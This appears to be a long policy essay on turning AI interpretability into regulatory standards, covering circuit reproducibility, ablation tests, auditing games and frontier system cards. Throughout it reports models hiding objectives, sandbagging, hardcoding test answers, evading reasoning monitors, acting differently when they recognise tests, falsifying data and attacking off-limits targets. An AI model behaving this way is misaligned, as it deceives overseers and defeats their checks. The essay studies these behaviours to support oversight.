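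Such networks may exaggerate the problem because they have spare capacity. When the researchers trained a network on several tasks at once, the number of explanations fell. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. In language models, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two circuits for the same exercise Mahale used. Both reached perfect accuracy, although they overlapped by only 4.1%.

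Differences between circuits would matter less if the circuits did the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five models for a copying task, varying how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits looked different, but in every model except the smallest, a core that most of them shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. So two analysts with different circuit diagrams could be describing the same mechanism.

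Mahale's results differ. The circuits agreed on which prompts they got right barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.015, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Much of this is probably because Mahale varied the search method, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept it fixed. If so, a standard should fix the search method first, and then compare circuits by what they do rather than which parts they include.

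A fixed standard would also have to say how to test a circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation test, such as whether to remove whole components or only the connections between them, and what to put in their place. No two of the earlier studies it compares made all six choices the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a test that kept every outgoing connection from a circuit's components inflated the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, compared with a test that kept only the connections the search selected. A law that required a circuit to "reproduce 90% of the behaviour" would therefore mean little until someone specified the test.

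Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict or control the model. Judging explanations this way is probably better for a regulator, who can check a prediction without knowing whether another explanation would lead to the same one.

### The papers that contradicted each other

Two peer-reviewed papers have also given conflicting accounts of the same behaviour, as *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes. Both studied small networks trained on group multiplication, for example combining two reorderings of five objects into one. In 2023 Chughtai and co-authors explained the networks through irreducible representations, which express each reordering as a matrix. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) argued that the network sorts the reorderings into blocks called cosets and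 works with those. It also warned researchers to treat any proposed mechanism as a theory until they had thoroughly tested it.

A third paper, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), found that the two earlier papers had described the weights of individual neurons correctly but lacked a precise account of how the neurons combine. It tested its own explanation with a program that uses the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, while a check that did not use the explanation took 2.20 seconds. The explanation did not hold for some of the 100 networks examined.

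A proof of this kind would make an excellent legal standard, because nobody would have to judge whether the explanation sounds right. But these networks do a single task with exact answers. Nobody could write down the correct output for every request a coding model might receive.

The episode also suggests that a regulator shouldn't accept peer review as proof that an explanation is correct. Reviewers passed both papers, and it took a third team working with similar networks to reconcile them. Outsiders can rarely attempt this with a frontier model. Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop shared guidelines through continuous public review, including tests against random baselines and on data that the analyst did not pick. They say that nobody should trust these guidelines until people have refined them in practice, and that they should not become a definitive checklist. A legislature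 that took this advice would ask developers to report which checks they ran, and wait before requiring them to pass those checks.

### How much an ablation proves

Ablation gives a regulator a measurable result, but that result can be misleading. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested a small model on choosing which of two cities is a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero changed almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also changed almost nothing. The neurons seem to supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs for any question of this type, and there was no sign that they held information about a particular capital.

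For the coding model, the equivalent check would set the suspect neurons to values taken from tasks that the model solved honestly. If the model still edited tests just as often, those neurons probably wouldn't be what separates cheating from honest work, even if setting them to zero reduced the cheating.

A second experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). When Yavuz copied the values of 12 neurons from the easier question of who the main character is, the model's answer changed to Simba. This kind of switch worked for 10 of 11, 10 of 11 and 8 of 10 questions in three small models, and never happened with random neurons.

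Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Between one and eight neurons were enough to cause the switch, depending on the question. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each cause it. This happened more often when the model's confidence in its answer was lower, although Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the data. A developer that names 12 neurons has therefore found one intervention that works, but may not have found the mechanism. Yavuz also cites earlier work in which later layers of a model compensated for parts that researchers had removed.

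The neurons had much the same effect when Yavuz reworded a question, but very little effect on other two-step questions. If an evaluator tested the coding developer's claim only on reworded versions of its original tasks, the result would look far too good. These are pilot results from a single author, with models of at most 1.7 billion parameters and no more than 11 questions per model.

### Finding planted flaws

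In an auditing game, researchers know the right answer in advance, so they can judge success without agreeing on what counts as a good explanation. In 2025 Marks and co-authors trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered its hidden objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. Because only one team lacked the samples, the effect of access can't be separated from that of skill. Still, a law that gave evaluators a model's weights but not its training data might withhold the most useful evidence.

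*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, much harder game in which a team examined five models, two of which hid their abilities during tests. To win outright, the team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that each harmless one was, and a referee had to find its evidence reasonably clear. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified one model correctly, having missed one sandbagging model and flagged all three harmless ones.

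Probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but they also reacted to quirks in the harmless models, and the team didn't know how far to trust them. In a second phase, the team could also train the models. Training on a single worked example was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. But training sometimes improved harmless models as well, and the team still got only two of the five right. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training to remove sandbagging, but consider it less reliable for detecting it.

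Human teams are expensive and can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer. *AuditBench* replaces them with an AI agent, which can investigate many models many times. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained each version not to admit to its behaviour. In one behaviour, which closely resembles the cheating described earlier, a model that can't solve a coding problem writes the expected test answers into its code and presents the result as a complete solution. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

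| Who searched | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams, Marks game | Included samples of training data | All three found the hidden objective |
| One team, Marks game | No training data | Did not find it |
| One team, Taylor and colleagues | Transcripts, prompts and activations | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| The same team, second phase | Training the models as well | 2 of 5 |
| AI agent, *AuditBench* | Ordinary chat | Success in 35.5% of runs |
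| The same agent | Chat and the best prompting tool | 58.0% |
| The same agent, easiest models only | Chat and tools that use the model's internals | 46.9%, against 40.2% with chat alone |

The best tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings of text, which the target model then continued. It didn't look inside the target model. Tools that read or changed activations helped only with some models. The gain of nearly seven points in the table comes from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. For models that had learned from example conversations, the same tools made almost no difference. For models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by three to four points. The average change across all four groups, weighted equally, is close to zero.

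The results for individual cases are more encouraging. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent detected the bias in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it detected the bias in eight runs, though it did so in 15 with each of two of the prompting tools.

The autoencoder also produced a good clue about the model that hardcoded test answers, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never tried that specific pattern. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may need less help to use such tools. Their success rates therefore depend on the investigator as well as the method, and might be higher with a stronger investigator using the same autoencoder.

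Planted flaws need checking before they are used in a test, because an investigator who misses a flaw that the model hardly ever shows hasn't necessarily done a bad job. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models before using them to test a new detection method. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. Only seven passed, and the new method worked on all seven.

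### Three clauses a regulator could write

Based on Mahale's study, a regulator could set a minimum level of reproducibility by requiring that at least 80% of the analyses on the official list support the filed statement. On present evidence, this would either rule out circuits or push developers towards statements too vague to fail. For now, a disclosure rule requiring developers to report the modal share would work better. A reader who saw "41%" beside a confident paragraph about early layers could judge how far to trust it.

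A standard based on the auditing games would set a minimum detection rate, such as "The developer's team must find at least 80% of the flaws that an independent body plants." Ten models are too few to show that a team's rate is above 80%, because a team whose true rate was exactly 80% would find all ten flaws about 11% of the time. To show it with 95% confidence, a team would have to find 14 flaws out of 14, or 21 out of 22.

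The clause also needs a limit on false alarms, because a team could catch every flawed model by flagging every model it tests. Ten guesses per model, as in *AuditBench*, would be too generous for the same reason. The independent body would also have to vary how it plants the flaws. The best prompting tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group of models, but on the hardest group no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two points.

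The third possibility is a behavioural change after ablation. The standard sketched earlier for the coding model, for example, would require the rate of file edits to fall from 12% to under 1% on unseen tasks chosen by an outside analyst. This is the most practical of the three, since analysts who disagree about circuits can still count edited files. If the analyst sees no edits, about 300 tasks are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If the analyst sees one edit, roughly 470 are needed.

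The clause should require Yavuz's replacement check as well as the limit on side effects and the comparison with random parts of the network. The tasks should differ from the developer's in substance as well as wording. Passing would show that the developer can control the behaviour on tasks like these, but not that it can do so in the worst case.

### Natural flaws and larger models

A high detection rate for planted flaws may not predict success with natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of the kind they used changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so a flaw that emerged gradually during ordinary training could be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues suggest that planted sandbagging could be either harder or easier to detect than natural sandbagging. Their models hid their abilities without reasoning about it in writing, which removed one way to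 catch them. But restoring these models' abilities may be easier than restoring those of a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own aims. A regulator therefore can't treat the detection rate from an auditing game as either a best case or a worst case.

An experiment could narrow the gap by using flaws that arose by accident. Developers sometimes discover a problem late and fix it. They could give the earlier version of the model to a team that hasn't heard about the problem and see whether the team finds it. Few such models would be available, and developers might be reluctant to hand them over.

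The other difficulty is size. The circuit experiments used models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and even the 70-billion-parameter model in *AuditBench* is probably much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The tasks are simpler too. Orgad and colleagues observe that many studies of mechanisms examine how a model predicts a single token, while people use language models to produce long outputs. The coding model might read a dozen files and run the tests twice before deciding to change one of the files. None of the circuit studies described here covers a sequence like that.

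Larger models might be easier to interpret in some respects. Méloux and colleagues found fewer competing explanations when a network learned several tasks, and frontier models learn a great many. But they also found more competing explanations in larger networks, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger in a frontier model. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

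## What developers publish about interpretability now

None of the three state laws requires a developer to publish interpretability results, so current system cards mostly show what companies disclose by choice. Anthropic regularly reports what it found inside a model before release. OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring what its models write while they reason, and is still investigating methods that read activations. Google and xAI organise their safety documents around behaviour and dangerous abilities.

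### Four developers, six questions

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is tens of thousands of words long and has a chapter on whether monitors can catch the model misbehaving. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four areas of severe risk (weapons, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation) and takes an "exploratory approach" to misalignment. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) aims to measure behaviour related to malicious use and loss of control, along with abilities that could help someone build weapons, hack or manipulate people.

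Anthropic spreads its interpretability work over many releases, so its column in the table combines several Claude models from 2026. Google's column is the oldest and covers Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a newer card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October 2026, and Google's practice may have changed between the two models.

| Question | Anthropic, Claude models | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | xAI, Grok 4.20 |
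|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which method does it name? | Sparse autoencoders, text descriptions of activations, suppression of internal representations | Monitors that read the written reasoning; activation monitoring under investigation | Tests under its safety framework | Tests of behaviour and abilities |
| Which behaviour did it examine? | Unspoken recognition of tests; reckless actions | Evasion of monitors; deliberate underperformance; recognition of tests | The four risk areas, plus misalignment | Malicious use and loss of control |
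| What did it find? | More deception when recognition of tests was suppressed | The reasoning reveals less than GPT-5.6 Sol's did | A brief overview, with some results withheld | Behavioural results for each risk |
| Does it report failures? | Yes, including an unresolved finding | Yes, including successful evasion | Hard to judge where results are missing | No interpretability in the stated plan |
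| Did the finding affect release? | Opus 4.7 went out with the question open | Astra went out, with wider monitoring | No interpretability finding in the outline | No interpretability in the stated plan |
| Could an outsider repeat it? | The method, on open models; the finding, only with access to Claude | Only with access to the full reasoning | Not from an overview | Behavioural tests need only ordinary access |

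Both Google and Anthropic have described tests without giving the results. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complains that Google did this often in its brief account of Gemini 3 Pro, and that Anthropic still did it several times in a 150-page system card. Both documents would violate a disclosure rule that required results as well as methods.

### Monitoring what a model writes

OpenAI relies mainly on Astra's chain of thought for evidence about the model's reasoning. The company tests three kinds of monitor. One is given only the chain of thought, another is given only the actions and outputs, and a third is given everything. OpenAI measures how much of the model's misbehaviour each one catches.

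The monitor that reads only the reasoning caught substantially less with Astra than with earlier models. Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and includes less incriminating content. In one test, telling the model that a monitor was present could lead it to write much less. When OpenAI told it to underperform on a test without being caught, it succeeded. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, so it measures Astra's ability to evade them rather than how often it would try.

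Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggesting that the length of task the model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. A monitor can then check only the model's actions. That is often enough when the model deletes a database, but it is much less useful when a model deliberately does poor safety research, because poor work can also be an honest failure. Activations would still be available. OpenAI includes activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating and accepts that it needs ways to audit models beyond their written reasoning.

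OpenAI released Astra anyway because its other tests suggested that the model was better aligned. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But OpenAI judged misbehaviour in this simulation by reading the chain of thought, which reveals less in Astra's case, so Astra's lower count may partly reflect missed misbehaviour. Missed cases are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because OpenAI's production monitor also covers actions, and a deleted file would be suspicious whatever the model had written.

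Another test avoids this problem because it counts only what the models did. OpenAI gave them extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that the result doesn't show how Astra would behave elsewhere, and a model that recognised the trap would get the same score as one that respected the boundary.

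OpenAI uses a second model to read Astra's chain of thought and judge how often its behaviour seems to follow from thoughts about being graded or watched. The company notes that this judgement does not establish causation. To find out whether such thoughts caused a model's behaviour, someone would have to change the underlying belief and run the test again, as Anthropic has tried to do.

### Anthropic's study of models that recognise tests

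A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, so searching its transcripts for mentions of testing can miss some cases. Anthropic looked for such cases in Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in early 2026.

It used a tool that turns activations into text, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe. One copy of the model (V) reads an activation h and writes a description of it. Another copy (R) reads the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the gap between the original and the rebuilt version:

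error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖

V's descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 had sometimes recognised an evaluation without mentioning it. If a description leaves out something important, R can't rebuild h well and the error rises. But nothing in the training directly rewards V for being truthful or even readable, so a fluent description could still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their cases with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts.

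A description of an activation can't show whether recognising a test changes what the model does. Anthropic investigated this by suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested and measuring its behaviour again. In its simplest form, such an intervention removes the part of an activation that lies along one direction v, where v has length 1:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

The rest of the activation stays the same. Suppression modestly increased misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.6, according to the system card passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

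The effect was stronger in the next model, Claude Opus 4.7. All Things How, a technology website, reports that fewer than 1% of transcripts in the main behavioural audit mentioned evaluation, although the share was higher in a simulated test of destructive actions. Yet when Anthropic suppressed the representations, deceptive behaviour rose more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic wrote that the finding needed further work, and released Opus 4.7 without fully resolving it. The company had also asked another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, to review a near-final draft of its alignment assessment. The review noted that staff had worked under time pressure and that questions about evaluation awareness remained open.

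The natural interpretation is that the model is honest in tests partly because it recognises them. But a direction that represents "this is a test" might also represent general caution, so suppressing it could make the model less careful everywhere. Suppressing random directions would show whether the intervention simply damages the model, but it wouldn't distinguish loss of caution from loss of test recognition. A better check might be to suppress the same direction on requests that resemble those of real users and give the model no reason to suspect a test. If deception rose just as much, loss of caution would be the more likely explanation.

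### Comparison with the stricter filing

In the strictest filing for the invented coding model, disabling a mechanism sharply reduced test editing, and an outside analyst got the same result. Anthropic's investigation has much of the same structure. It identifies an internal cause, intervenes on it and measures the behaviour before and after, which is far more specific than a statement such as "We used probes before release."

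In this case, suppression made the behaviour worse, so a regulator would need to cap the rate after suppression. Suppose the coding model edits tests in 1% of audited tasks, but in 5% once the developer suppresses its recognition that it is being tested. Under a 2% cap, the model would pass an ordinary audit but fail one with suppression. The developer would have to report both rates in its filing, and someone else would have to choose the tasks.

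An outside analyst checking what Anthropic found in Opus 4.6 would depend on the company for access to Claude's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and versions of their interpretability tool for popular open models. Other researchers can use these releases to test whether the method works in general, but not to check the Opus 4.6 findings.

Other interpretability claims are closer to the one-line summary in the coding example. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them. That finding matters because a model that knowingly breaks a rule probably needs a different remedy from one that misunderstands it.

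The strength of the claim depends on details that a summary leaves out. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online guide to the methods Anthropic used on the earlier Mythos Preview, describes a sparse autoencoder trained about two thirds of the way through the network. Its features had labels such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Researchers then used gradients to find the features that mattered, by estimating how much a small change in each one would change the output. These estimates can be wrong, and a feature with the "guilt" label might also activate when the model merely reads about wrongdoing. To support the word "aware", a filing would need to show how often the feature activates during harmless work and what the model does when researchers switch that feature off.

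### Whether a finding can stop a release

Anthropic has continued to release models and to report evaluation awareness in them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this has had modest effects on its behaviour so far. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, more often voiced suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. The company also uses training monitors, internal transcripts and outside tests, and it rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low.

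Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 raised its overall assessment of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of a series of incidents, not an interpretability result.

A published threshold can make it easier to challenge a release decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz asks what results would have changed Anthropic's mind about the biological and cyber risks of Mythos 5.2, and finds no clear answer. He can be more specific about automated research, because Anthropic's policy refers to a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic stated that its use of the model did not double the pace, but Mowshowitz cites a point estimate of 1.88 (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28) and argues that Anthropic could not rule out a doubling. A day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in an investor filing that it had determined it met the threshold, based on the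 progress it expected from future models.

Anthropic published an unfavourable result from the suppression experiment on Opus 4.7, but no policy specifies how large a rise in deception would be too large. An outsider can therefore argue that the company should have waited, but can't show that it broke its own rules.

### How much outside evaluators can check

Outside evaluators get more access to models than the public does, though usually for a short time and a limited purpose. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days to study whether the model would speed up AI research. METR did not assess the model's alignment, so its evaluation is not evidence for or against Anthropic's claims about the model's internals. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

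Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, tested Astra for three days and could see its chain of thought for two of them. In one exercise, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half the samples. OpenAI's card includes Apollo's conclusion that, because of this and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

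AISI had a similar difficulty with worse behaviour. It gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. The result would be much less alarming if Astra attacked only when it correctly concluded that it was in a simulation. AISI was still running experiments to find out whether this was the case.

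Anthropic's suppression method could help answer both questions. If OpenAI gave AISI access to the activations, AISI could suppress the representation of "this is simulated" and see whether the number of attacks rose or fell from 60. Apollo could do the same with its data exercise. This may be the most valuable possible use of interpretability in these system cards for a regulator, because it would make the behavioural tests easier to trust.

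### Whether a race to the top followed

Amodei predicted in April 2025 that disclosure would lead companies to compete on safety. At about that time, several companies were publishing less than their critics wanted. Fortune reported that experts had criticised Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro as thin, that Meta's card for Llama 4 was similar in length and detail, and that OpenAI issued no technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a frontier model.

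Anthropic was publishing long system cards before California's law took effect in January 2026. The law therefore can't have started the practice, though companies could have anticipated it from September 2025. A July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, put the Claude 4 card at 122 pages, with 29 on alignment and two on external evaluations. The card for Opus 4.5, published that November, was about 150 pages.

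Some practices now look similar across firms. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) had a separate section on evaluation awareness and reported tests by AISI and Apollo. A year later, OpenAI's Astra card covered the same subject and included results from the same two organisations. Both companies also publish change logs. Six days after releasing the Astra card, OpenAI added to its account of the tests' limitations and removed a plot it thought was causing confusion.

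It is hard to say how much of this is due to competition. Companies that build similar models face similar problems, and OpenAI would have had to deal with evaluation awareness even if Anthropic had never written about it. The July hacking incident gave OpenAI another reason to explain itself. The law probably helps preserve the practice, since it requires a summary of any outside evaluators' involvement, but it took effect only after Anthropic had set the example.

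Interpretability has spread less than alignment testing. The clearest sign of change is OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Goodfire, which may lead to published findings in 2027. So far, though, one company has done most of the publishing, and it already led the field when Amodei made his prediction. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz still found OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's.

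A longer document doesn't always make a decision easier to check. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* proposes that a reader should be able to follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. It finds that readers can only partly trace the decisions of the companies it studied. The Astra card does reasonably well on this test, because OpenAI reports the loss of monitorability, explains why it released the model anyway, describes the added monitoring and warns what further decline would mean. Anthropic now presents its argument about misalignment as a set of changes from the previous assessment. This avoids repetition, but Mowshowitz worries that a company can dismiss each small change and keep an argument that no longer holds.

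### What companies leave out

Readers can't tell from published findings how often interpretability works, because developers choose which findings to publish. If the coding developer tries 20 analyses of test editing and reports only the three that gave a clear result, readers see three successes and no failures, just as they would if it had tried only three. Anthropic published the Opus 4.7 result, which suggests that it doesn't hide everything unfavourable, but nobody outside the company knows what else it tried.

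Comparing system cards shows how open companies are about interpretability better than it shows how well they understand their models. A company that publishes nothing may still do good work. It might keep a useful probe secret to protect a competitive advantage, or to keep its results out of the training data of later models. A company with a strong research group can also fill a chapter of its system card with findings that had no influence on its product.

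A disclosure rule could partly solve this problem by requiring developers to file a list of planned analyses before running them, as Mahale did with GPT-2 small, and then report every result. The coding developer would have to report all 20 results, including the 17 that showed nothing. The developer could still add an analysis halfway through if it labelled the analysis as unplanned.

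## How similar rules have worked in other industries

Governments have used disclosure rules and performance standards for decades, on kitchens, factories, houses and cars. In the four cases below, the official record looked good for years, but people had to measure the harm another way to find out whether it had fallen.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began issuing hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, so the main change was that diners could see the result. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its score before the letter grades were introduced. Afterwards, a restaurant earned about 5% more with an A than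 with a B. Inspection scores also rose by about 5%.

Their best-known finding concerned illness. In 1998, hospital admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. The simplest estimate of the effect subtracts one change from the other:

−13.3 − 3.2 = −16.5 percentage points

Their full model, which also used other digestive disorders as a comparison, put the reduction at 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators had cited the illness result in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

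Ho and his co-authors also extended the hospital data from five years to 26, and the result no longer held. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had peaked in the south of the state in 1994, and illness was still falling when grading began. When the researchers applied the original model to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading rules, they found the same apparent effect. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) gives estimates that imply a drop of about 27% in those counties, similar to the drop in Los Angeles.

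Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion, arguing that Los Angeles had still improved relative to central and northern California, and that its grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho think an effect on neighbouring counties is unlikely, because the rest of southern California improved just as much and just as soon, while inspectors would have needed months to grade the restaurants in Los Angeles alone. The outbreak seems the better explanation, especially because much of it apparently came from a single egg ranch and the state responded by tightening egg safety.

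This doesn't prove that grades are useless. Los Angeles had only 309 to 431 of these admissions a year, so a 20% effect would prevent roughly 60 to 90 of them, and one outbreak could hide that. An earlier version of the reanalysis, *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure* (2017), acknowledges that better study designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports on a later study that compared New York City with the rest of the state and found fewer infections after grading began.

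Grades also put pressure on the people who award them. After the change in Los Angeles, scores clustered at 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were probably ignoring a violation to help restaurants that would otherwise have just missed an A. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge*, which examines more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found grade inflation in San Diego. If a law published a grade for each AI developer's explanations, the evaluators would feel the same pressure, and many would also depend on developers for their fees.

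### Reported pollution in the United States

Frontier AI laws rely mostly on what developers report about themselves, so the US Toxics Release Inventory is a closer comparison than the Los Angeles grades, which came from government inspectors. Under a 1986 law, larger manufacturers must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures, but the law doesn't limit the releases.

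Reported releases of over 300 chemicals fell by more than 45%, according to *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a research proposal on the programme. The proposal says nobody can tell how much of the fall the reporting duty caused, because there are no release figures for plants that did not have to report. Bui, who studied petroleum refineries, concluded that disclosure may have contributed to the decline but was not the only cause.

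Some of the decline may also exist only in the reports. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with readings from EPA monitors, and found that large reported drops did not always match the readings. Reported releases can also fall because a plant no longer has to report. Suppose the law exempts any plant that uses less than 10,000 pounds of a solvent a year, and a plant that uses 10,100 pounds releases 2,000. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, its reported releases fall to zero, though it probably still releases about 1,960. *What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) used data from Massachusetts to study how such thresholds distort conclusions about environmental performance.

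Mistakes can make a company look worse as well as better. ProPublica, a news organisation, investigated a hot spot of cancer-causing air that the inventory showed in Portland, and found that it wasn't real.

The EPA does look for errors in the figures plants report. *TRI Data Quality* says the agency checks for plants whose figures change sharply, and for plants that hold large amounts of a chemical that evaporates easily but report that little of it reaches the air. An AI regulator could run similar checks cheaply. It might question a developer that reported the same detection rate for three successive models, or compare a claim that probes catch nearly all test tampering with the developer's incident reports. But it would need the detection rates first, and none of the three state laws requires developers to report them.

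### New Zealand's leaky buildings

In the early 1990s, New Zealand stopped prescribing how people should build and began specifying how buildings should perform. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the government wanted more innovation and efficiency. Under the new code, in force from January 1993, outside walls had to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage, and builders could choose how to do this.

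Many of the resulting homes leaked. Water got behind the cladding and rotted the timber frame, where neither owners nor inspectors could see it, and builders kept using the same designs. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, cite an estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the financial liability, roughly 6% of the country's annual output. They write that many people see the crisis as a canonical example of how not to implement performance-based regulation.

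Officials approving a house could not observe the result the code required, so they had to predict from plans and site visits whether a wall would stay dry for years. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* blames weak feedback in a system that left implementation to local authorities. It also finds that the regime had no effective way to manage uncertainty about what a new system will lead to, which it distinguishes from risk that people can assess. Insurance and lawsuits didn't make up for this, because they failed to identify and price the main causes of the leaks. In *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, May (2007) finds gaps in accountability when regulators of buildings, food and nuclear plants moved from prescribing actions to regulating systems or results. He warns that these gaps can allow subtle forms of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve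 the industry it oversees.

An independent verification organization under the FRONTIER Act would be in much the same position as a New Zealand building inspector, because it would have to predict how a model will behave in use. If one organization discovered that a common type of probe fails on newer models, the others would need to know before they approved more models based on that probe.

New Zealand replaced the failed regime in 2004 but didn't go back to prescribing methods. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a thesis on the failure, describes the new regime as more conservative but still performance-based.

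### Volkswagen's emissions software

Unlike New Zealand's code, US emissions law sets a numerical limit on how much nitrogen oxide a car may emit, and a laboratory can measure this precisely. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, in The Regulatory Review, recounts how Volkswagen still evaded the limit for seven years. Some of its diesel engines couldn't meet the limit without losing performance, so the company installed a device to evade laboratory tests, according to *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions*, in Resources. The device's software detected when a test was under way and reduced emissions only during the test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

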